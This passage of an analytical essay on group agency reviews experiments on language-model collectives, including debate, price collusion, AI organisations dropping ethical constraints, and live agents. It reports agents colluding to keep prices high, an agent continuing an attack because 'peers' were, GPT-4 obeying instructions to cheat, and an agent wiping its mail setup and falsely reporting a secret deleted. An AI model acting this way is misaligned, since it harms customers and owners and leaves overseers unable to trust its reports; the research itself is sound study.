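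If everyone in the emergency department followed fixed rules, the proposition would show that the queue is at most a trivial agent under every strong abstraction that keeps its inputs distinct. The proposition no longer applies once the scheduling program learns from missed appointments or the doctors change their habits. But that alone would not make the queue an agent, because parts can adjust without jointly pursuing anything.

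Jørgensen and colleagues hope such results can help with AI systems meant to check each other, such as two language models that argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. The check fails if the debaters collude. Proposition 16 can give little assurance against collusion if the debaters adjust their strategies to each other, as capable ones presumably would.

It is also unclear which parts of a system count as mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues leave this undefined, so one can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and their method finds an agent in only one of the two versions. Jørgensen and colleagues rely on the same distinction, so the objection seems to apply to their test too.

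An LLM agent is hard to classify. Its weights may never change after training, yet it may stop calling patients if it receives a message that calls no longer work. The proposition could apply if the message is an ordinary input, since the agent then has a fixed rule, but not if the message changes the agent's mechanism. Kenton and colleagues offer a practical guide for repeated situations. A change to a mechanism lasts through many rounds, so the system has a chance to learn about it, while a change to an ordinary variable affects a single round. By this standard, the agent adapts if it is told about a lasting change and adopts a new policy, but one still has to decide where one round ends and the next begins.

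### Voting rules that make a country more or less of an agent

Exact matches between two models are rare outside mathematics, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a group resembles one agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from the world total, and they differ in how much. The simulation then reduced the citizens' appetite for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new levels. Each country used one of three voting rules:

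- **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting.** Citizens report their utility functions, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Payments ensure that nobody gains by lying. If pollution *q* is worth 6*q* − *q*² to one citizen and 2*q* − *q*² to another, they would choose levels of 3 and 1 on their own. Their total is 8*q* − 2*q*², which is highest at 2.
- **Median voting.** The country picks the middle one of its citizens' preferred levels. If three citizens want 1, 2 and 9, the result is 2.
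- **Random dictator.** The country draws one citizen by lot and follows that citizen's preferences.

The high-level model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how changes in the citizens' preferences affect the countries' preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues tested the network on 500 new examples against a baseline that ignores the changes and predicts the original levels. For the random dictator, the baseline predicts the average of those levels over many draws.

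| Voting rule | Error when treating countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result mainly confirms that the method works. When citizens' utilities have this form, their sum does too, so each country is exactly an agent by construction and the remaining error comes from the learning. Median voting doesn't guarantee that a country is an agent, so its low error is more interesting.

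Under the random dictator, a country pursues the goals of one randomly drawn person, and the next draw may pick someone with quite different goals. The baseline error is nearly four times as high as under the other rules, presumably because no single prediction can fit the results of a random draw. These countries may therefore still have a stable tendency despite the poor result. A fairer test would check whether the range of outcomes over many draws shifts as a rational agent's choices would.

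Even the median result is weaker evidence of agency than it looks, because the network could choose the countries' preferences so freely. A country that maximises *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*², where *Q* is the world total, settles on

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

For any five pollution levels, one can solve this equation for values of *A*/*B* that make all five rational. The network received the changes in all 1,000 citizens' preferences and could set *A*/*B* separately for each country. In principle, it could therefore match any outcome that depends systematically on those changes, whether or not countries behave like agents. The lectern example has a similar problem, because somebody chose the lectern's desires to fit its behaviour.

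A stricter test would let each country's preferences depend only on its own citizens and then predict how the country responds to changes abroad. Jørgensen and colleagues used changes abroad to estimate *D*/*B*, which could be checked against further changes of this kind. Comparing the results with those of a network that predicts pollution directly, without assuming that countries have goals, would also help. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and it shows how to approach the question quantitatively.

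### From goals to moral reasons

A group can pass all of these tests without any capacity for moral judgement. ACME, the company whose constitution stops it from considering environmental harm, would pass easily, since it changes its plans whenever something else becomes more profitable. List uses Pettit's word *conversable* for organisations that do have this capacity, meaning that people can challenge them with moral reasons and they can justify themselves. List says this ability can come from the members or from something like an ethics committee, as long as the organisation as a whole has it.

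Jørgensen and colleagues do not offer a test for this ability. They change what the group's actions bring about, or what its members want, and check whether its behaviour follows a utility function. By analogy, a moral test would have to change the moral reasons while leaving the group's other interests as they were.

Suppose the hospital's board had assumed that waits were equal for everybody, then learns that patients who need an interpreter wait longest. The hospital's income, legal risks and reputation stay the same. This news gives the board a reason to act if it responds to fairness, but not if it cares only about the budget. The experimenter would also have to change the financial incentives while the facts about fairness stay the same, for example by offering a bonus for full rooms, to see whether the board still protects these patients when doing so costs money. Giving different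 boards good and bad arguments for the same policy would show whether the quality of the reasons affects what they decide.

The experimenter would also need to vary the board's membership. If the board acts on the news only because one conscientious doctor sits on it, the response may be hers rather than the board's. The case for crediting the board is stronger if it still responds after she leaves, because its procedures bring such findings to her replacement's attention.

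Even after a successful experiment, anyone could still describe the fair board as maximising a utility function that includes a penalty for unequal waits. In the terms of Jørgensen and colleagues, it would then be the same kind of agent as the board that cares only about money. Testing the board with unfamiliar wrongs would help, as it would with the program that orders blood products. A fixed penalty for unequal waits between language groups would protect patients who need an interpreter, but not deaf patients who miss their turn because staff call out names. A board that understood why the first delay was unfair should be able to recognise that the second is unfair too, without a new rule.

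## Experiments on groups of AI agents

The tests proposed for the hospital's board are imaginary, but researchers have run simpler ones on AI agents. They give the same task to one copy of a language model and to several copies working together, then compare the results. Because every copy is the same model, a systematic difference must come from how the copies are arranged, including what each one gets to read. The naming game showed that groups can settle on a word that no copy favoured alone. Talking also helped some groups preserve a shared lake. Researchers have also tested whether a group will approve of harm, or cause it, when a single copy would not.

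### Dilemmas discussed in pairs and threes

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to his death to save five. A model working alone explained its view and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree on a rating. Each copy then gave a final rating in private.

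Models approved of the harmful acts more in groups than alone. The overall effect was 0.31 on the logit (log-odds) scale, so the odds of a rating at or above any given point on the rating scale were about 1.36 times as high in a group (*e* to the power 0.31). For example, if half of a model's solo ratings of a dilemma were 4 or more, about 58 percent of its group ratings would be.

The shift came from personal dilemmas, in which someone harms a victim directly. The effect there was 0.594, enough to raise that 50 percent to 64 percent. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that kills one person and saves many. The effect did not differ reliably between pairs and groups of three, but it varied by model, from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, which shifted significantly only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma 3.

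Groups of people shift in the same direction. Psychologists think this may be because people in groups care more about consequences, care less about moral rules, or are less reluctant to act. They separate these explanations by varying whether an act has the better outcome and whether it breaks a rule. A human experiment that Keshmirian and colleagues use for comparison found only greater sensitivity to consequences. Averaged over the six models, the LLM groups looked similar, since their approval rose significantly only for acts that had the better outcome and broke no rule. But the models differed widely. GPT-4.1's groups became more approving only where the better outcome required breaking a rule, while Llama 3.3's groups became more approving even of some decisions with the worst outcome.

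Keshmirian and colleagues also suggest that some groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. This is hard to reconcile with their figures, because they report a rise in impartiality for all models combined but negative estimates for five of the six models individually.

If a hospital acted on such ratings, the shift would be a morally significant output, but it gives no reason to think there is another agent besides the copies. The release committee could hold a view that most of its members rejected, whereas these copies seem to have persuaded each other. In an example discussion that Keshmirian and colleagues print, both copies still gave high ratings in private.

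### Conformity and long texts

In that example, an enemy doctor in an occupied country will kill one of a parent's two children in painful experiments, and will take both if the parent refuses to choose. One copy rates the choice of a child at 2. The other answers with 3, the first moves to 4, and the second to 5. The rating reaches 6 by the eighth message and stays there until the end, and one copy goes up to 7 in private. In nearly every message, the copies praise the previous message and repeat its arguments.

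Conformity seems to be part of this, but it would not raise the average by itself. If two copies start at 2 and 4 and move towards each other, they meet at 3, their original average. Something must also push them in one direction, and in this discussion each copy tends to go slightly further than the last. Models may habitually agree with whatever they read and then add to it.

The length of the text may also cause the shift. A solo copy reads only the dilemma before answering, while a copy in a group also has thousands of words of discussion in its context when it gives its final rating. Keshmirian and colleagues did not test a solo copy with an equally long text. Researchers could have a single copy write all twelve messages to itself, or show it a finished discussion between two others. If its ratings rose just as much, group interaction would not be necessary to explain the shift.

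The simplest version of this explanation, that any long text makes a model more lenient, does not fit the results well. Impersonal dilemmas also led to long discussions, but the ratings did not change. In dilemmas about harm through inaction, groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 even moved away from the utilitarian answer. But a long text full of sympathy for someone facing a terrible choice might still make a model more lenient, regardless of who wrote it. Without the missing comparison, the experiment shows that discussion changes moral ratings, but not that the change requires more than one participant.

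Conformity may also matter outside the laboratory. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, conducted by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One agent noted that the attack went beyond its intended task, but gave as its reason for continuing "task impossible, peers doing it". This reason mentions the other agents, but a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of what it does.

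### A consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents behave when they do office work, rather than how they rate imaginary acts. Ten of the 12 tasks are requests to a consultancy, for example to raise the profits of a regional bank. Each request resembles a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company (one lender had pursued growth through discriminatory loans). Either a single agent or an organisation of agents writes the proposal. In the organisation, copies of the same model work as managers, specialists and interns, and exchange emails until one of them has put the proposal together.

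Another language model graded every proposal for effectiveness, using criteria from consulting competitions, and for ethics, using eight principles adapted from the constitution Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. The ethics score therefore measures how well Claude's proposals follow its developer's published standard, which is narrower than measuring whether they are right.

The other two tasks are for a software team, in which a project manager divides up the work and programmers approve each other's code. In one task, the team builds a system that recommends 50 news articles. The system's effectiveness score rises with the number of views, and its ethics score falls with the share of misinformation. The researchers assigned more views to misinformation. In the other task, the team builds a system that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening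 reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. This system is judged effective if it keeps costs low and ethical if it misses few cases.

All scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows the organisation's score minus the single agent's for two Claude models, Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5.

| Task | Effectiveness, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Effectiveness, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
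|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, organisations in the consultancy setting scored lower on ethics than single agents, by almost half of the scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. On the original scale from 1 to 7, the gap was 2.92 points with refusals and 2.27 without them. Human raters judged 74 proposals and also preferred those of single agents, with an average of 0.72 against 0.38 for organisations.

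Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and identified two causes. One is the division of labour. An agent that only searches the web or projects revenue does its task without considering whom the plan will hurt, and teams tend to drop constraints that nobody writes into a sub-task. Single agents saw the whole problem and always discussed ethics. In the news task, they usually added fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while the teams rarely did.

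The other cause is that members fail to correct each other. In the consultancy, agents that raised ethical concerns by email got no answer, and their colleagues then stopped writing to them. In one software run, a programmer devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without comment.

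Role-play probably does not explain the gap, because the single consultant also received the list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing. Long texts do not explain it well either, since the trouble came partly from agents that saw too little of the problem.

Not every model showed the gap. Sonnet 4, another Claude model, showed it clearly, but GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both arrangements, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format. The title of an earlier version of the paper had "are" instead of "can be", and the current, weaker wording fits these results better.

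The experiment gives good evidence that an organisation of AI agents can produce bad outputs that a single copy of Opus 4.1 would mostly have avoided. It also gives a little evidence that the organisation is itself an agent, because it completed its proposals even when some members refused to take part, much as the airline would have dropped its route even with different staff. But every organisation got its goal from the client's request, and the remaining members' willingness to pursue that goal explains the result without assuming an additional agent. Stronger evidence would require changing the consequences of the client's plan and checking whether the organisation adapts like a single decision-maker, as the test based on causal abstraction requires.

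Some members recognised that a plan was wrong, but the organisation had no procedure that allowed their objection to stop it. Even if their emails expressed real moral understanding, the organisation could not apply that understanding to the plan, so it would not meet Storrs-Fox's condition for blame.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when people who would act if they were alone fail to act in a group because each leaves it to the others. The classic experiments, by John Darley and Bibb Latané in 1968, concerned bystanders in an emergency. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five Claude models and tried to remove it. Several of the researchers had also worked on the earlier experiment with Shen.

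Their basic team has a project manager and eight programmers, who report to the manager and cannot write to each other. In the sepsis task, the system must decide about 100 patients, of whom 28 have sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500. The team should catch at least 95 percent of the cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, which is impossible. Catching 27 of the 28 cases means treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of

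(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The system can treat at most 14 patients within the budget, so it would miss at least half of the cases. The agents have to decide which goal to compromise and by how much.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the basic team's system caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than a single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicts how well a team of its copies will behave on another.

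To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished system on real data, whether any agent noticed that it was missing patients, and whether any agent then tried to fix the problem. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than single agents. An agent that had written one module might never run the whole system, and one that saw a failure might say that fixing it was someone else's job, explain it away or ignore it.

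They then compared several arrangements statistically. The table's middle column gives each arrangement's gain over the basic team, in percentage points of cases caught, averaged over the five models. The last column gives the gain that remains after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
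| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage ((24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 0.84). The safety lead is one of the eight programmers, who is asked to make the whole system safe and may change any file. Before dividing up the work, the manager writes the safety document, which states what the whole system must achieve. The document hardly affected testing or noticing, and seems instead to have made each programmer more cautious.

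Only the combination of lead and document reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. Having agents review each other's modules did not, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole did not either. Srinivasan and colleagues included results from a single agent with an explicit safety reminder in their target range, so the successful teams did not match single agents just because they had a reminder that the single agents lacked.

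These results are also evidence against the idea that long texts cause group effects. A team with a safety lead has as many members as the basic team and produces plenty of text, yet it protects patients about as well as a single agent does. The protection depends on which agent has the task of looking at the whole and the power to change it.

The link to diffusion of responsibility is less certain than the effect of the arrangements themselves. Srinivasan and colleagues randomised the arrangements but not whether agents tested and fixed the system, so runs in which agents tested it may have differed in other ways too. The model that read the transcripts also had access to the number of patients each system had missed, which might have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the three behaviours account for only 16 percent of the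 single agent's advantage, and that share may be due to chance.

Of the three claims, the experiment again supports the claim that the group produced a bad output. It leaves less need to posit a further agent beyond the members, because much of the harm to the sepsis patients is explained by what particular members did not do. It does not show that anyone deserves blame. "Responsibility" here means having the job of checking. A programmer who sticks to the assigned module is following instructions, and Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an agent that constantly went beyond its assigned task could also be dangerous.

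### Dividing the work to catch mistakes

Human institutions divide work partly to make it more reliable, as when a company has one person approve payments and another audit them. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applies this idea to a system that writes documents. A Composer drafts a text from a set of sources. A Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and sends it back if it contains an unsupported claim. A Critic then judges whether the text is clear and complete. The Critic cannot open the sources, so it cannot use knowledge of them to fill gaps in the argument.

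The Corroborator rejected 381 of the 733 documents it checked, or 52 percent. In one project, the Composer had the impossible task of summarising the themes of a body of research from only a list of search results with titles, authors and snippets. It first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. Its next attempt, a request for clarification, also failed. A plain list of the publications passed the Corroborator but earned only 28 points out of 100 from the Critic. The Composer then refused to invent anything, though nobody had told it to refuse, and proposed four alternatives, for which the Critic gave it 85 points.

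This is the best illustration in these experiments of a group that behaves better than one of its members did at first. It is weak evidence that the structure was the cause. Waites did not compare the system with a single agent that checks its own drafts, and he acknowledges that such a comparison is still needed. The rejection rate does not reveal how many of the rejections were correct. The Critic's scores rose by 25 points on average between first and last drafts, but a project ends successfully only when its score reaches 85, so successful projects are bound to end with high scores. The system also wrote the paper about itself, under his direction, and had read about institutional design while doing so. (In an earlier project without such reading, it moved towards refusal in a similar way.)

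Waites deliberately restricts what his agents can see, although narrow tasks led Shen's organisations to drop ethical constraints. The two findings are compatible because every requirement in Waites's system belongs to an agent that examines the complete draft and can block it, and nobody in Shen's consultancy had that role for ethics. Srinivasan's reviewers could also block work, but they checked one module at a time, which may be why they helped so little.

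If the structure did cause the refusal, it produced a morally better output. Such a system is also closer to a group agent than a pair of copies in conversation is, because it keeps a record of what it has established, works towards a goal and uses its own verdicts to decide what to do next. Its honesty still depends on a standard that its designer chose, and the procedure gives the agents no way to question whether that standard is right. The system therefore falls short of List's conditions for bearing responsibility.

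### Sellers that keep prices high

Agents can also produce a harmful result when each works for a different owner, without the common task that an organisation has. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set the prices of competing products over 300 periods. Each copy had instructions to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. It received both firms' past prices and its own sales, but it could not send messages and had no information that its rival was a program.

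With a unit cost of 1, the demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47. At that price neither seller gains by changing its price alone, and each earns about 22 per period. If both charge 1.92, each earns about 34, which is the most they can earn together. But if one seller cuts its price to 1.65 while the other still charges 1.92, the first earns about 41 and the other earns 20. The sellers are therefore in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

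Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and the agents kept their prices above the competitive level with both. One set repeated that profit came first, and with it the agents earned nearly as much as a monopolist that owned both firms would. The other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales, and with it the agents set lower prices. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

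The agents' written plans explain part of this. Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by an average of about 5 percent of the difference between the monopoly price and the cost. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by a similar amount.

Whether prices stay high also depends on how a firm uses the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical products, where the cheaper one gets every customer and competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price every period. Prices fell towards the competitive level when agents saw only a summary of past results and chose a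 mixture of prices for the next 25 periods. An inspector who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the reason prices stay high or fall.

Something similar may already happen in real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research on German petrol stations with a single local rival. Profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That software was not based on language models, but the finding matches the experiments, in which the effect also depends on the pair of agents.

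The pricing experiments come closest of all these to Floridi's distributed morality. They support the claim about output well, at least for anyone who thinks it is bad that customers overpay.

Describing the two sellers as one monopolist predicts their prices quite well under the first set of instructions, but much simpler sellers can also reach high prices without acting as one. Bichler and colleagues also tested a simple learning rule that keeps an average of the profit from each price and favours prices that have earned high profits or that it has rarely tried. Two copies of this rule ended up 93 percent of the way from cost to the highest permitted price, although each learned only from its own profits. A better test of whether two sellers act as one monopolist would make one product more expensive to produce. A monopolist would shift sales to the product that costs less to make, even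 if that left one of the two firms with almost nothing, whereas two sellers that each protect their own profit would not.

The case for blame is weaker still. In their plans, the agents discuss profits, competitors and price wars, which shows at most that they anticipate each other's reactions. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not, and called collusion illegal and unethical. A merchant could ask the same question in good faith, receive the same answer, and still end up with an agent that helps keep prices high.

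## Experiments on groups of humans and machines

A merchant can tell a pricing agent to raise profits without saying how. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can give a machine instructions this vague.

### Cheating by instruction

Their main task is a standard measure of dishonesty. Each participant saw ten die rolls, reported each one, and earned the reported number in cents, whatever the die showed. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

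In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those with a program instructed it in one of three ways:

- **Explicit rules.** The participant stated which number to report for each of the six possible rolls.
- **Training examples.** The participant chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from. One set was honest, one contained some inflated reports, and one consisted only of sixes.
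- **A broad goal.** The participant set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

Of the people who reported for themselves, 95 percent were honest. The share fell to about 75 percent with explicit rules, 50 percent with training examples and 15 percent with the dial. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty was nearly the same as in the first experiment.

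Someone who cheats by rule has to write "when I roll a 3, report a 6", which is hard to see as anything but a lie. With the dial, she only moves a pointer towards profit, and the program raises randomly chosen rolls until the reports add up to a higher total, such as 50. She never asked for a particular false report, and the program has no concept of truth. Each lie therefore depends on both of them, although only she wants the money. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest and that a vague instruction spares them this discomfort.

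That can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell when people had to spell out every rule. The dial may also exaggerate the effect. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14 percent of the time, close to the actual figure. Results were similar with different labels at the ends of the dial, but some participants may still have assumed that a middle position was a sensible default. This doubt applies less to the training examples, since people in a separate test mostly predicted correctly what the program would do with each set.

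### Human helpers and language models

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, one for a human helper and one for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not clearly ask for more of it from the model.

GPT-4 nearly always obeyed instructions to cheat as much as possible, while many human helpers reported the true rolls, even though they lost part of a bonus by doing so. The difference remained when some helpers of each kind unknowingly received instructions meant for the other kind, so it was not because people wrote more bluntly to machines.

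A further experiment replaced the dice with income that participants had earned and had to declare, with a 35 percent tax going to the Red Cross. Here people did ask machines to cheat slightly more than human helpers. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income and human helpers to declare 85.0 percent. Across the two tasks, human helpers carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, while the four models carried out about 95 percent with the dice and 60 percent with the tax. Ending the instruction with an explicit ban on misreporting was the most effective remedy. With the dice, general reminders about fairness seldom stopped the three newer models from cheating. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

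The human helpers' behaviour provides some of the evidence needed for Storrs-Fox's argument about mixed groups. The helpers could read the request and were free to ignore it, and many used their moral judgement at their own expense. Replacing them with a model that follows such requests removes a check that people may not have known existed.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that delegation made people behave better in a game where a group risks losing its money unless its members contribute enough. The effect may differ from that in the dice game because a program for the group game commits its user to a plan, whereas one for the dice game can help its user hide a lie.

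### Bots in human networks

Machines can also change how people treat one another. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, gave a colouring puzzle to online groups of twenty players connected in a network. Each player chose green, orange or purple and could see only the colours of their direct neighbours. The group had five minutes to ensure that no two neighbours shared a colour, and faster groups earned more.

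Groups often got stuck although every player was choosing sensibly. Suppose Ana and Ben are neighbours, both are green, and each also has an orange neighbour and a purple neighbour. Neither can reduce the number of conflicts by changing colour. But if Ana turns orange anyway, her orange neighbour may then be able to turn green, which would resolve the conflict.

In some groups, bots took the place of three players. They usually chose the colour with the fewest conflicts, but in some conditions they picked a colour at random 10 or 30 percent of the time. With 10 percent randomness and the bots in the best-connected positions, 17 of 20 groups solved the puzzle, compared with 20 of 30 groups without bots. The median time fell from 232 to 103 seconds. In the same positions, bots that never chose at random left groups stuck for longer, and bots that chose at random 30 percent of the time caused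 too many new conflicts. The bots with 10 percent randomness also reduced lasting conflicts between people who had no direct link to a bot. But people were less satisfied with their neighbours the more randomly the bots behaved.

Groups with bots did clearly better than groups without them in only one of the nine combinations of randomness and position (*p* = 0.015), and that result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons (9 × 0.015 = 0.135). A joint test did indicate that the conditions differed (*p* = 0.024).

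*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) describes an experiment in which people were tempted not to cooperate, unlike in the colouring puzzle, where everyone wants the same result. Groups of 16 people played for 30 rounds. In each round, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or keep the money. Players also got occasional chances to cut a tie or form a new one. In most conditions, each person had one bot as a neighbour, and some of these bots offered extra chances to change partners. The table shows the average share of people who cooperated, with eight groups per row.

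| What the bots offered | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change of tie with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new tie to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to drop a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that only set an example by always cooperating did not stop the decline in cooperation, and neither did bots that copied their neighbour's last choice. Offering new ties to cooperators backfired because it connected them to defectors. Offering people a chance to cut ties with defectors let cooperators group together, and some defectors then began to cooperate.

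Part of the success came from having more chances to change partners. Cooperation fell by 28.7 points without bots and rose by 19.0 points when bots offered people the chance to drop defectors, a difference of 47.7 points. Random offers account for 29.6 of those points, leaving about 18 for targeting defectors. People decided whether to cut a tie, so the bots could not exclude anyone, and the increase in cooperation was in people's own behavior.

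A single bot with five ties also raised cooperation in groups of 16. It first cut its own ties to defectors and connected to cooperators. It then gave the people it was connected to chances to drop defectors, and introduced them to more cooperators once their neighbours were all cooperating. In both the 2017 and 2020 experiments, the bots had similar effects whether or not people knew about them.

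### Cooperating with a language model

In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. In each round, both players gained 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 37 points and the other player gained none. After every round there was an 80 percent chance of another.

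People cooperated in 49 percent of rounds when they could not talk to the model. One conversation before each game raised this to 84 percent, and talking before every round raised it to 85 percent. When two people played together and talked before every round, cooperation was about 8 percentage points lower than with the model, though the gap was no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three of the seven games.

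This cooperation need not reflect concern for the machine, because players benefit from cooperating when the game is repeated, as the hospitals did when they lent each other interpreters. Over an average game of five rounds, against a partner that answers defection with defection, a player who always cooperates earns 5 × 30 = 150 points, while one who always defects earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105.

The most common strategy seemed to be copying the partner's last move when the partner was a person, and always cooperating when it was GPT-5.2. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the difference to the human side, but the partners also behaved differently. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so people had less to retaliate against. To separate the effect of what people think of a machine from the effect of how it plays, an experiment would need to vary one while holding the other fixed.

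### The effect of the label

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied 2,234 human participants but labelled some of them as AI on the other players' screens. Groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split and leave out the third. Players did not know whether the others saw them as human or AI, so their own label could not directly change their behaviour.

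In groups with both labels, players presented as AI earned about 18 percent less per round than players presented as human (£0.725 compared with £0.879). When players presented as human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points for the "human" and 2.4 for the "AI". Most of the earnings gap came from worse terms rather than exclusion, since "AI" players joined 83.5 percent of the final agreements and "human" players 88.2 percent. The gap was nearly as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, so people who send an AI to bargain for them may earn less.

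People may not object to the decision to delegate itself. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) compared cases where a partner chose to hand a decision to a language model with cases where the model took over at random. People treated the partner about equally well in both.

In another experiment, reported in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) grouped three people with one simple bot, which they presented as either a person or an AI. Each member had 100 tokens per round and could put any number into a common pool. The pool grew by half and was split equally among the four, so for each token contributed, the giver got back only 1.5 / 4 = 0.375 tokens. The label made no detectable difference to how much the 236 participants contributed, and the analysis ruled out an average difference of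 5 tokens or more. Participants mainly followed what the group had contributed in the previous round.

Mutzner and colleagues think the label had no effect because participants saw only the group's total. They could not tell what the supposed AI had contributed, and could not withhold tokens from it without also withholding them from the people. In the bargaining game, a player could offer less to the "AI" alone. This explanation is plausible, but the two games differ in many other ways. Researchers could test it by showing half of the groups in the token game what each member contributed.

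### Two weeks with live agents

Laboratory games give people and machines only a few choices. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave LLM agents much more freedom. Six agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, had their own virtual computers, email accounts, lasting memories and access to a chat server. Each had an owner, the person who set it up and had authority over it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, often trying to make them fail.

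The agents' written instructions named their owners, but the agents often did what anyone asked if the request did not look harmful. They tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently or most urgently, and some gave an owner's private information to other people. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents had no stable picture of whom they served or who else their actions might affect.

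The agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. One agent, Ash, agreed to delete a confidential email for someone other than its owner. It had no tool for deleting a single message, so it wiped its own mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the email still in the mailbox and had to reinstall the mail software. In another case, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding but kept responding.

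Such reports can defeat human supervision. An owner who understands why a secret matters still can't protect it if the agent falsely reports that the job is done. A group whose moral understanding comes from its human members therefore also needs accurate information about what its machines do.

Some interactions between agents helped. An agent called Doug learned that another agent, Mira, had granted a request that Doug had refused. Doug warned Mira, and Mira adopted a more cautious policy. But another time, the two agents confirmed each other's faulty reasoning.

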